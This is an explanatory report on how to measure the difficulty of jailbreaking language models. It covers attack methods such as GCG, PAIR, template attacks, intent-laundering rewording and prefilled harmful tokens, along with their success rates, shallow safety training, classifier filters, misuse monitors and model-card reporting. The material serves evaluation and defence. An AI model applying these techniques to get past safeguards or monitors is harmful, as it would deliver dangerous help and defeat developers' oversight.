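Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric", and a simple probability model supports this. Suppose an expert has the same small chance of finding a jailbreak in every minute of work. Search times then follow an exponential distribution, and if two models are equally hard to break, the chance that one search takes at least r times as long as the other is 2/(1 + r). Luck alone would produce a difference of at least 40-fold about 5% of the time, and at least tenfold about 18%. The institute's main result is unlikely to be luck,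 because the institute has far more experience than one search per model and knows why the first system was broken so quickly. Still, testers comparing two models by time should repeat the search with several people.

More recent timings involve different targets and different access. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. That is close to the seven hours of a year or so earlier, but safeguards may still have improved, because the topic was different and Davies says the team's own methods improve whenever the defences do. The team also uses software that sends thousands of prompts automatically, and the time in hours doesn't include the cost of running it.

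The institute then tested GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that FAR.AI could not break. According to OpenAI, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing, often within hours. The testers could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor, see its exact rules and watch its verdicts as they worked, none of which an ordinary attacker can do. They could also adapt, unlike FAR.AI's attacks. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each reported jailbreak, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

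At $200 an hour, ten hours of an expert's time would cost $2,000, well below $14,200. The two results are consistent because FAR.AI's bound applies only to attackers who search the way FAR.AI did. Outsiders without special access probably need longer than the institute's team. A determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, according to the notes to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave. FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break an open-weight model.

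People have also reported jailbreaks of both strong models outside these tests. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions one that made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks. It also says an alleged jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, limited to a narrow part of cybersecurity, led the US government to shut down access to the model days after its launch.

OpenAI has since begun to report something closer to a work factor. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the share of cases in which the model avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts by an adaptive attacker, for increasing values of n. Astra does better than earlier models on this test. On a separate set of cyber jailbreaks, OpenAI says Astra refuses 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59%. Nobody can convert that difference into hours or dollars. The system card's jailbreak tests leave out the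 filters that an attacker would also have to get past, and their fixed prompts came from attacks designed to beat earlier GPT models.

### Computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure effort in floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications a computer performs. Running text through a model takes about 2 × P × L of them, where P is the number of weights and L the number of tokens. A model with 4 billion weights that writes 250 tokens needs 2 × 4 billion × 250 = 2 trillion operations, or 2 TFLOPs. The total for an attack includes the operations used by the target, the judge and any model that rewrites prompts. GCG also needs many extra passes through the target to choose its suffix.

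A risk-compute curve shows how the attack success rate rises with the average computation spent per request, as the attacker makes more attempts. Compute to 50% risk is the amount at which the attack has succeeded on half of the requests. For the two small Qwen models that nearly tied on average success rate, it was, in TFLOPs:

| | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
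| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

JailBroken took the least compute against both models, and they nearly tie again under it. The extra safety training raised the compute an attacker needs by 16%. The difference is probably real, since the 95% margins are 0.8 and 1.8 TFLOPs, but it is too small to deter anyone. For an attacker who could use only PAIR, the increase would be 43%. The two models' risk curves also cross under PAIR, with SafeRL riskier on a small compute budget and the original riskier on a large one, so even a compute figure can hide a difference if it comes from a single point on the curve.

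An attack can also succeed equally often on two models but need different amounts of compute. PAIR succeeded on 75% of requests to both SafeRL and Tulu3-DPO, an open model with 8 billion weights. It took 44.8 TFLOPs to reach 50% risk on SafeRL and 79.9 on Tulu3-DPO. Part of that gap is because Tulu3-DPO has twice as many weights.

These totals don't fit the published formula very well. The judge has 8 billion weights and read about 2,000 tokens for each verdict, which comes to 32 TFLOPs, more than the entire total given for JailBroken. Comparisons between models are therefore more reliable than the absolute amounts. Either way, computation is no obstacle to an attacker who uses templates. Running JailBroken on 200 requests took at most about an hour on one graphics card, or half a cent per request if the card rents for $1 an hour.

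Cost can be a serious obstacle to attackers when a model has better safeguards. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, which would cost more than $700,000 at a rental price of $1 per GPU-hour. The best jailbreak it found initially succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

### Expensive to break, or just expensive to run?

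Bigger models can look more robust just because they need more computation for every reply. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 7 billion weights. With the GCG attack, the computation needed to reach 50% risk rose from 20.0 TFLOPs on the smaller model to 399.7 on the larger one, a factor of 20. But each GCG step uses up to 15 times as much computation on the larger model, which accounts for most of the increase. The JailBroken attack took 2.8 times as much computation on the larger model and still succeeded on 94% of requests, against 99% for the smaller one.

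Dollar prices have the same weakness. Multiplying the average cost per jailbreak by the number of jailbreaks gives a total of about $3,700 for FAR.AI's random search on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. Gemini's price per jailbreak is 4.8 times Grok's because the search found 3.5 times as many jailbreaks on Grok and cost about 1.4 times as much on Gemini. A company could therefore make its model look harder to break by raising its fees, which wouldn't affect an attacker using a free account or a stolen card. Reporting the number of attempts next to the cost would solve this problem.

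Prices also depend on what the attacker already has. FAR.AI's prices cover only the usage fees of an attacker who already has its toolkit, test requests and automated judges, not the wages of the people who built them. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that the figures are useful mainly for comparing models, and they varied their assumptions to check whether the comparisons hold. Without a screen, the typical price rises from $164 to $925 for Grok and from $393 to $3,300 for Gemini. The order of the models never changed, but the size of the gaps did, so "Gemini is harder to break than Grok" is a much safer conclusion than "Gemini costs 2.4 times as much to break".

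Usage fees also leave out the cost of replacing banned accounts. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that resellers make replacements cheap, and suggested that providers require a minimum deposit.

### When the second attacker pays nothing

Once someone finds a jailbreak, other people can copy it for free. If someone spends $14,000 to find one and 1,000 people use it before the developer blocks it, the cost is $14 per person. The ten-minute break in the institute's comparison was quick because other people had already done the work. The cost of discovery therefore matters most for attackers who work alone and for jailbreaks that developers fix quickly. Developers can't fix copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

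The cost of finding a jailbreak still matters even though jailbreaks can be shared. Widely shared prompts tend to stop working, which is why Timm and colleagues wrote their own versions of public techniques. People who find a valuable jailbreak may also keep it secret so that nobody patches it.

As FAR.AI's launch statement points out, an attacker refused by one model will probably try another. The price that matters to the attacker is therefore the lowest among all the models capable enough to help. GPT-5.6 Sol's resistance protects the public much less if the attacker can get equally good instructions from Gemini for a few hundred dollars, although OpenAI still has good reason to care whether its own model is the source.

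### Whether the answers are any use

A cheap jailbreak is of little use if the model then gives wrong answers. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax. In the interview, Gleave describes two studies of it with very different results. Researchers at ETH Zurich trained models to refuse mathematics questions, which are harmless but easy to mark, then jailbroke them and found that accuracy fell by up to 92%. More recent work from Anthropic found almost no loss in some of the newest commercial models. Gleave thinks more capable models may handle the distraction of a jailbreak better.

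Tests of dangerous skills support the newer result. When OpenAI turned off blocking, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks under the best automated jailbreak and 83.6% without one. The UK AI Security Institute reports that models under its universal jailbreaks answer nearly as accurately as a similar model with no safeguards. But testers choose which jailbreaks to report, and a crude one found by random search may degrade the answers more.

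Small losses in accuracy add up over many steps. If a project takes ten answers and each is right 90% of the time, all ten are right only about 35% of the time. FAR.AI's judges checked whether replies were specific and relevant, but not whether they were accurate, so its prices are for answers that look useful. If the jailbreak tax were larger for Gemini than for Grok, the real gap between them would be wider than the gap in prices.

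The requirement that a jailbreak be universal partly deals with this, because finding a new jailbreak for each step would be too expensive for someone who needs help with dozens of them. But Gleave also says that testers may focus too much on universal jailbreaks. A person who lacks one crucial step only needs a jailbreak that works on a single request, which could be much cheaper to find. FAR.AI's prices don't cover that attacker, so two models with the same price for a universal jailbreak could differ in how much it costs to get help with that one step.

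## Why does one model turn out easier to exploit than another with the same score?

GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on plain requests, but FAR.AI's attacks worked only on Gemini. OpenAI and Google publish too little about their training and filters for outsiders to say exactly why, but researchers have tested several likely causes on other models. The best evidence comes from experiments that change one thing, such as a training stage or a filter, and attack the model before and after.

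### Refusals that depend on the first few words

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Refusals nearly always start the same way. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, sent 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, which began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. They then took the base model, the version before any safety training, started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", and let it continue. The table gives the share of replies that a GPT-4 judge considered harmful:

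| | Normal reply | Reply that starts with the apology |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base | 68.6% | 2.1% |
| Llama-2-7B, safety-trained | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-7B, base | 85.4% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-7B, safety-trained | 2.1% | 0% |

With five words of apology, a Llama model with no safety training ties at 2.1% with Google's safety-trained Gemma. Safety training can therefore produce a good benchmark score by changing little more than how replies begin. If h is a harmful reply to request x, and h₁ is its first token, then

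P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁).

Suppose training cuts the first factor to 0.001 in two models, but the second factor is still 0.9 in model A and has fallen to 0.01 in model B. The chance of the harmful reply is then 0.09% in A and 0.001% in B, so both look nearly perfect on plain requests. But if anything gets the reply past its first token, the chance of the rest following is 90% in A and 1% in B.

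To see whether real models had this weakness, Qi and colleagues compared the safety-trained and base versions token by token along harmful replies. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. At position k it is

D(k) = Σ P_trained(v | x, h₍<k₎) × ln[P_trained(v | x, h₍<k₎) / P_base(v | x, h₍<k₎)],

where the sum runs over every token v that could come next and h₍<k₎ is the reply so far. The divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so safety training had hardly changed how the models would continue a harmful reply once it was under way.

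The usual training methods make this outcome likely. People who write example refusals naturally refuse from the start, not halfway through a harmful answer. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, and once nearly all of those open with a refusal, training hardly ever penalises the harmful text that could follow a different opening.

Qi and colleagues then deepened the training. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, and in about half of the training samples the reply began harmfully and then turned into a refusal. They also mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model useful. Attack success rates (ASRs) fell on every test, including these:

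| Attack | Original model | After deeper training |
|---|---|---|
| Reply already has five harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| GCG's computed suffix | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Many different sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The original model already gave almost no harmful replies to plain instructions, so a benchmark of plain requests could hardly have shown the improvement. The model became only slightly less useful, with its win rate against an older OpenAI model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. These results are strong evidence that shallow training made this model easier to exploit. However, the model is old and small. GCG also still worked on nearly a fifth of the instructions after the change, so shallow training was only part of the problem.

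Later research has also looked for shallowness inside the network. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) describes one study that traced safety in Llama models to 50 attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, and another that found 5% of neurons accounted for more than 90% of the effect on safety. If so few parts produce the refusals, an attack only has to disrupt those parts.

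*ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment of the conversation and a decision before it replies. The trained and untrained versions then differ throughout the assessment, most of all near the decision. But when the researchers overwrote the decision, the reply became safer or less safe accordingly. The reply's safety therefore still depends heavily on one point in the text, although the training also made the reply itself more resistant after a wrong decision.

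### Refusals that depend on familiar wording

Safety training can also tie refusal to the wording of a request. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, had a language model reword harmful requests from public test sets in less conspicuous language, with instructions to keep the harmful purpose. Across ten models, the mean ASR on AdvBench rose from 3.86% to 87.54%. Two of the models, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, had been tied or nearly tied on all three test sets:

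| Test set | GPT-4o, plain | Gemini, plain | GPT-4o, reworded | Gemini, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0% | 0% | 81.2% | 95.7% |
| StrongREJECT | 0% | 0.7% | 84.0% | 94.1% |
| HarmBench | 0.5% | 0.5% | 89.0% | 83.0% |

Gemini was weaker on reworded requests from AdvBench and StrongREJECT, by more than sampling error can explain. It did better on HarmBench, but that 6-point difference is within the margin of error of about 7 points. Rewording therefore exposed a weakness shared by both models far more than it exposed a difference between them.

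The jump may be somewhat exaggerated because GPT-5.1 both reworded the requests and judged the replies. If its rewording accidentally made a request less harmful, it could also have graded the reply too harshly. That seems unlikely to explain a rise of more than 80 points.

The harmless requests that models refuse also provide evidence. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) argues that a model trained to refuse a request for help with a fake testimonial video can come to associate refusal with innocent parts of the request, such as "create a video" or "can you help me". In the models' internal representations, the harmless requests they refused were closer to such phrases than the ones they answered were.

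More refusal training doesn't necessarily fix this. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-tuned versions of a small reasoning model, called SafePath and STAR-1. Both refused 100% of harmful requests that were stated outright, but they refused less reliably when the harmful aim was only implied. They also refused many more harmless prompts than the original model, with rates of 41.2% for SafePath and 36.4% for STAR-1, up from 1.6%.

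### Have the models seen the test?

A model may refuse familiar wording because the exact test items were in its training data, or because its developer adjusted it until it passed a public benchmark. Either would inflate its score. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) warned that developers might accidentally include the benchmark's instructions in training, and proposed a private version. It said it was unclear how serious the problem would become.

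Repetition within a benchmark would make a leak worse, because a developer who trains on a few of the repeated requests has in effect trained on many more. Golchin and Wetter found that more than 45% of AdvBench's requests were nearly identical to at least one other. After they merged the close matches, 207 distinct requests remained out of 520.

The best direct comparison of public and new prompts is *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025). It tested ten guardrail models, which are separate classifiers that flag harmful messages, on 1,300 public prompts and 145 newly written ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2 fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%, which made it the more accurate of the two on new prompts.

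Some of the other gaps between public and new prompts are misleading because the two sets have different shares of harmless prompts. Nearly two in five of the public prompts were harmless, compared with one in 14 of the new ones, so a guardrail that lets almost everything through scores much better on the public set. Young's totals imply that Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and 19% of the harmful new ones, although its reported gap is 26 points. Qwen3Guard's drop is real, since it caught about 91% of the harmful public prompts and 30% of the harmful new ones.

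Even that drop doesn't prove a leak, because the new prompts were less explicit than most of the public ones. Young acknowledges that the results can't distinguish the effect of memorised test items from that of harder wording. Golchin and Wetter's experiment has the same limitation. A cleaner test would compare public requests with private ones written by the same people in the same plain style.

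Researchers can also look for traces of memorisation. Text that a model has never seen usually contains a few words to which the model gives a very low probability, so unusually few such words suggest that the text was in its training data. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) used this check on Llama-2-7B-Chat and found little sign that the model had seen the study's fine-tuning datasets. The same check could be used on safety benchmark prompts. For now, the evidence that scores on familiar prompts overstate safety is good, but the evidence that leaked items are the reason is weak.

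### Filters and monitors around the model

A developer can also make a model harder to exploit without changing it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers that screen conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet for chemical-weapons content. In a test with 10,000 synthetic attack prompts, the classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, according to the news site NeuronFeed.

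Simple arithmetic shows why such a filter can have a large effect under attack and almost none on a benchmark of plain requests. An attack succeeds only if the model complies and the filter misses it, so

ASR with filter = ASR without filter × share of harmful replies that the filter misses.

The reported rates imply that the filter missed about 5% of the attacks that got past the model (4.4/86). Suppose the model alone answers 2% of plain harmful requests and the filter misses 5% of those too. The filter then cuts the rate on plain requests from 2% to 0.1%, a drop of 1.9 points, compared with 81.6 points under attack. A benchmark with 200 requests would often fail to detect the 1.9-point difference, so the filtered and unfiltered models could appear to tie.

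The formula assumes that the filter's miss rate stays the same, but attackers can adapt to a filter, as they have adapted to other published defences. Anthropic reports that participants in a bug bounty programme for its first classifiers found one universal jailbreak.

Filters also add computation and can refuse ordinary conversations. The first version needed 23.7% more computation and refused an extra 0.38% of 5,000 ordinary conversations, or about 19. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage design that uses less computation. A small probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% to a larger classifier. The system's computing overhead is 3.5% of the previous generation's, which would be about 0.8% of the computation needed to run the model. It refuses 0.05% of real traffic, and testers found serious weaknesses in it at a 43% lower rate than in a single large classifier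 that checked every exchange.

Developers can add or loosen filters after launch, so one set of weights can become harder or easier to exploit within weeks. After the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak, Anthropic brought the model back with a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, as Poireault reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026). Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms. The model still blocks work with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for biology, but it tested the model in July, so that finding applies to the stricter version.

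Some safeguards act only after the model has replied. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation for misuse right after its response. On Claude Fable 5, this method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considers potentially harmful, and 94% of the most serious ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, 100,000 conversations would produce about 78 correct flags and 999 false ones. Each assessment therefore includes a priority score to help human reviewers decide where to look first.

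A monitor like this doesn't change the ASR in a laboratory test, because the attacker already has the reply. It can still make real attacks harder by leading to bans.

The evidence for filters is strong because the same model was tested with and without them, but most of it comes from the company that built them. FAR.AI's results offer some outside support. Timm and colleagues say that developers could prevent the jailbreaks they found with publicly described methods that other companies already use, including screening inputs, reasoning and outputs separately. But their comparison covers only four models, so it can't separate the effect of filters from the effect of better training.

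### More protection for some harms than others

Developers concentrate their effort on the harms that worry them most. Anthropic's first classifiers covered chemical weapons, and a filter for chemical weapons does nothing to stop fraud. Davies says this uneven effort is why the UK AI Security Institute needed hours to get past one model's safeguards on biological misuse but only minutes on other harms. It also helps explain why a system card can describe a model as robust while people online quickly get it to produce something offensive.

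FAR.AI found a similar pattern in Grok 4.5, which improved on Grok 4.3 only in biology. A model's weak domains don't seem to depend on how the attacker searches. Across the five domains and the two models that attacks broke, the success rates of random and expert-guided attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93. The expert mostly did better than random attacks in the domains where random attacks already worked.

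Training data may contribute too. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a study that found safety training sets cover some kinds of harm more than three times as heavily as others. They suggest this imbalance as a reason why breaking Qwen3-4B-SafeRL takes up to five times as much computation on some topics as on others, but they didn't retrain the model on a more balanced set to check.

There is strong evidence that protection is uneven. Davies's explanation is well informed because his team works with most of the leading developers. It is less clear how much of the unevenness comes from filters and how much from training, but an average over topics can hide it in either case.

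### Training that comes after safety training

Developers train a model in stages, and a later stage can undo some of the protection from an earlier one. The effect is visible in Tulu 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, because its developers released a version from each stage. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate example replies. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains it on pairs of replies in which people or another model preferred one to the other. Finally, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards the model when a program confirms that its answer is correct, for example on a mathematics problem.

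Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked the 8-billion-weight version after each stage, with ten attempts at each of HarmBench's 200 requests:

| Stage | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| DPO | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| RLVR | 54% | 79% | 90% |

The model was hardest to break after the first stage. DPO made it weaker against all three attacks. RLVR made a large difference only against templates, where the increase from 67% to 90% is far outside the margin of error of about 2 points. A developer who tested the last stage only with GCG would have seen almost no change.

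Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that DPO fits the model too closely to a fixed set of preferences with few attacks in it, and that rewards for right answers do little to reinforce careful refusals. They didn't test either explanation, though Tulu 3's developers also saw safety decline after these stages. The comparison is strong evidence that later training can weaken a model, but it covers only one family. The table also doesn't include plain requests, so it doesn't show that the stages would have tied on an ordinary benchmark.

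Qi and colleagues report a case in which two models started nearly tied. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful replies to 1.5% of requests and Gemma-1.1-7B to 1.8%. After both were fine-tuned on the same harmless task, summarising conversations, Llama's rate rose to 23.4%, while Gemma's was 2.0%. When the task was instead writing database queries, the gap was smaller, with 15.4% for Llama and 2.8% for Gemma. A company planning to adapt one of these models to its own work could not have predicted this difference from their original scores.

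The researchers prevented most of the damage by limiting how much fine-tuning changed the first few tokens of a reply. Llama's rate after the summarising task was 3.2% instead of 23.4%, and its summaries were almost as good. This also supports the idea that the model's safety depended heavily on those first tokens. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* reports that safety also lasts longer when the safety training data is less similar to the data used for later fine-tuning.

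### Do more capable models resist attacks better?

A simpler explanation would be that smarter models are harder to fool. They might better understand what a user wants however the request is worded, and follow their developers' rules more reliably. If so, a buyer could use an ordinary test of ability to predict how easily a model can be exploited.

Davies compared models' robustness in the institute's contest with Gray Swan to their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. More capable models were slightly more robust, but the trend accounted for only 9.7% of the variation (R² = 0.097). If the chart covers all 22 models in the contest, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.13 to 0.65, so a moderate relationship is still possible. Davies attributes the larger improvements to targeted investment in classifiers and training.

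Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, found a much closer relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. They had language models attack other language models in more than 500 pairings, using two automated methods, 50 harmful requests and up to 25 attempts. All the targets had the same safety instructions, which kept the success rate of plain harmful requests low. The researchers measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. More capable targets were harder to break, with an R² of 0.80, and more capable attackers succeeded more often.

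What matters in their model is the gap between the two. If a and t are the attacker's and target's MMLU-Pro scores as fractions, the gap is

δ = ln[a/(1 − a)] − ln[t/(1 − t)],

and for a typical target, ln[ASR/(1 − ASR)] = 1.5δ − 0.7. Panfilov and colleagues assume that a human attacker would score 0.898. The formula then gives an ASR of about 62% against a target that scores 0.80, and 14% against one that scores 0.95. They predict that human attackers will become less effective as models improve.

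The two results differ partly because the 0.80 excludes the early Llama models, which were much harder to break than their ability would suggest. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to heavy safety training, and they conclude that such training is worthwhile even against far stronger attackers. Excluding these models makes sense for describing the others' behavior, but it removes the best evidence that a developer's effort can matter more than the model's ability.

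The attackers also differ. Many of the attacking models were weaker than their targets, and the formula predicts low success rates in that case. People in a contest can learn from one another and reuse a trick on many requests, which Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge their two methods don't capture. When the attacker is at least as capable as the target, the target's ability seems to offer little protection. Ehghaghi and colleagues used a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights to run PAIR against models from the same family. The attack succeeded on 99% of requests to the smallest model and 97% of requests to one the same size as the attacker.

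Capability may therefore be a reasonable guide to how well a model withstands weak automated attackers, but it doesn't explain well why some models withstand experts better than others. The model that took the institute much longer to break on biology than on other topics was equally capable in both tests, but its developer had protected it far better on biology.

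## Which statistics should a model card report?

A buyer can learn that a model is well protected on biology but badly protected on fraud only if somebody publishes a separate result for each. Developers began writing model cards to provide this kind of breakdown. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every trained model come with a one- or two-page record of how well it works, for whom and under what conditions.

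"Model Cards for Model Reporting" asks developers to break results down by factors such as age or lighting, and by combinations of factors, with confidence intervals where possible. One of its examples is a model that detects smiles in photographs. When the model labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than it was for other groups. A single accuracy figure would have hidden this difference.

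Mitchell and colleagues show why combinations matter with a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The women the company hired were white secretaries, and the Black people it hired were male factory workers. The judges reasoned that it could not have discriminated against Black women because it hired many women and many Black people. Jailbreak results can hide a weakness in the same way. A model may do well on chemical-weapons requests overall and against automated rewriting overall, but fail when an attacker uses automated rewriting on chemical-weapons requests.

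Mitchell and colleagues noted that a model card is only as reliable as the people who write it, and they doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading results. They also recommended outside audits and adversarial testing.

### What developers publish now

Cards have grown a great deal since then. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has 212 pages, and its card for Claude Fable 5, from June, has 319. Some of the extra length is useful. VentureBeat reported that the Opus 4.6 card splits its results on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, by product, number of attempts and whether safeguards were on. The table adds figures from two later cards, as reported by Digital Applied (2026) for Fable 5 and The Decoder for Claude Opus 5:

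| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |

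Opus 4.6 looks either unbreakable or easy to break, depending on the row. The repeated attempts also show that its risk is spread unevenly across targets. About a fifth of the targets on the graphical interface survived 200 attempts, whereas fewer than 1% would have survived 30 if every attack had the same 17.8% chance of success.

The meaning of the Fable 5 figure depends on its denominator. If attackers succeeded in 0.41% of scenarios after 200 attempts at each, the model is very hard to break. If they succeeded in 0.41% of attempts, and every attempt had the same chance of success, they would break about 56% of scenarios within 200 attempts at each. A card should therefore print the denominator next to every rate.

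On Gray Swan's test, Opus 5 scored 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for the older Opus 4.8, 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5. By the power formula for comparing two models, about 460 independent scenarios per model would be enough to distinguish 2.0% from 5.5%, but distinguishing 2.0% from 2.6% would take about 9,800. Without a confidence interval or a sample size, a reader can't tell whether the smaller difference is just chance. Opus 5 also had no failures in 129 browser scenarios, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 2.3%.

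Benchmark papers often omit intervals too. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 such papers, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra reports results for repeated jailbreak attempts without filters, while Anthropic's 57.1% figure is for prompt injection with safeguards in place, so the two companies' figures can't be compared.

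An outside tester's results are more useful for comparing developers. Gray Swan writes its own tests, runs new releases on them and publishes every result. It now has reports on 78 models, including Google's Gemini 4 Neon. But its headline figures for chemical and biological weapons give the chance that a single attempt breaks the model's safeguards, so they don't show what happens when an attacker keeps trying.

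### One model sold in two versions

Anthropic sells the same model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 has filters for biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser filters for vetted customers. Each section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair names the version tested. The standard tests of harmful requests used Mythos, which gave undesirable replies to single harmful messages somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. Mythos did better with the system prompt that Anthropic adds in its own chat service. A customer who uses Fable through another company's app gets the filters but may not get that system prompt, so neither result quite matches that customer's setup.

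Even the developer can mix up the versions. Two days after Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it corrected charts in three sections that had the name Mythos instead of Fable.

A model card can easily give two counts of successful breaks, one that includes those on a fallback model and one that leaves them out. When Fable 5's filters catch a request, a less capable Claude model answers it. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post (paddo, 2026), reports that every successful break in the Fable 5.1 card's attack tests ran on the fallback model. Including these breaks makes sense for a buyer, whose users would have received harmful help from the service, while the other count suits someone who wants to know whether attackers can get at Fable's own, stronger abilities.

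### A specimen entry

Suppose two invented models, Alder and Birch, tie at 2% on 500 harmful requests, with 100 in each of five harm categories. A card entry that shows the difference between them could look like this:

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Public, filters on | Public, filters on |
| ASR@1, plain requests | 2.0% (1.1–3.6%) | 2.0% (1.1–3.6%) |
| ASR@10, plain requests | 11% | 18% |
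| ASR@100, plain requests | 27% | 75% |
| ASR@10, fixed templates | 31% | 20% |
| ASR@10, automated rewriting | 24% | 62% |
| Weakest category under the best attack | Fraud, 44% (35–54%) | Chemical weapons, 71% (61–79%) |
| Search for a universal chemical-weapons jailbreak | None in 120 expert-hours | Found after 3, 5 and 9 hours |
| Harmless requests refused | 6% | 2% |
| Real successes that the judge missed | 8% | 9% |

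The single-attempt rate describes what happens when someone asks once and gives up. Its interval is useful because it shows that the two models' true rates could differ by up to about 1.7 points in either direction, despite the tie. But the interval doesn't account for a faulty judge or badly chosen requests.

ASR at several values of k shows how quickly each model's risk of being exploited rises with repeated attempts. Developers should fix those values before testing. They should also report how much the attempts differed from one another and whether the provider would have banned the account partway through, since either can make the figures misleading.

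Results by attack family show that Alder does worse than Birch against templates but better against rewriting. The entry also needs to state the attacker's budget, because "automated rewriting" could mean three attempts by a small open model or 100 by one of the best available. Developers may still choose families that they have already trained against.

The weakest category matters most to anyone worried about a particular serious harm. To avoid exaggerating the weakness, the testers would identify the category with one set of requests and measure it with another, so the 44% and 71% would each come from 100 new requests. Even an accurate figure can mislead a reader who compares only the numbers, since 44% on fraud and 44% on chemical weapons would be very different problems.

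The search for a universal jailbreak comes closest to measuring what a determined attacker would face. Three searches on Birch succeeded in a total of 17 hours, an average of 5.7 hours each. If a jailbreak is equally likely to turn up in any hour, the 95% interval for that average runs from about 2.4 to 27 hours, so publishing only the average would suggest far more precision than three searches can give.

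The testers found nothing for Alder, and how much that means depends on how hard they looked. The rule of three works for hours as well as requests. Finding nothing in 120 hours is consistent with a true rate of up to 3 finds per 120 hours, so the average search probably takes at least 40 hours. If the testers had stopped after six hours, the lower limit would have been two hours, and they couldn't have told whether Alder was harder to break than Birch. Anthropic writes in its Fable 5.1 card that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". To judge a statement like that, readers need to know how many hours the testers spent, how skilled they were and what access they had.

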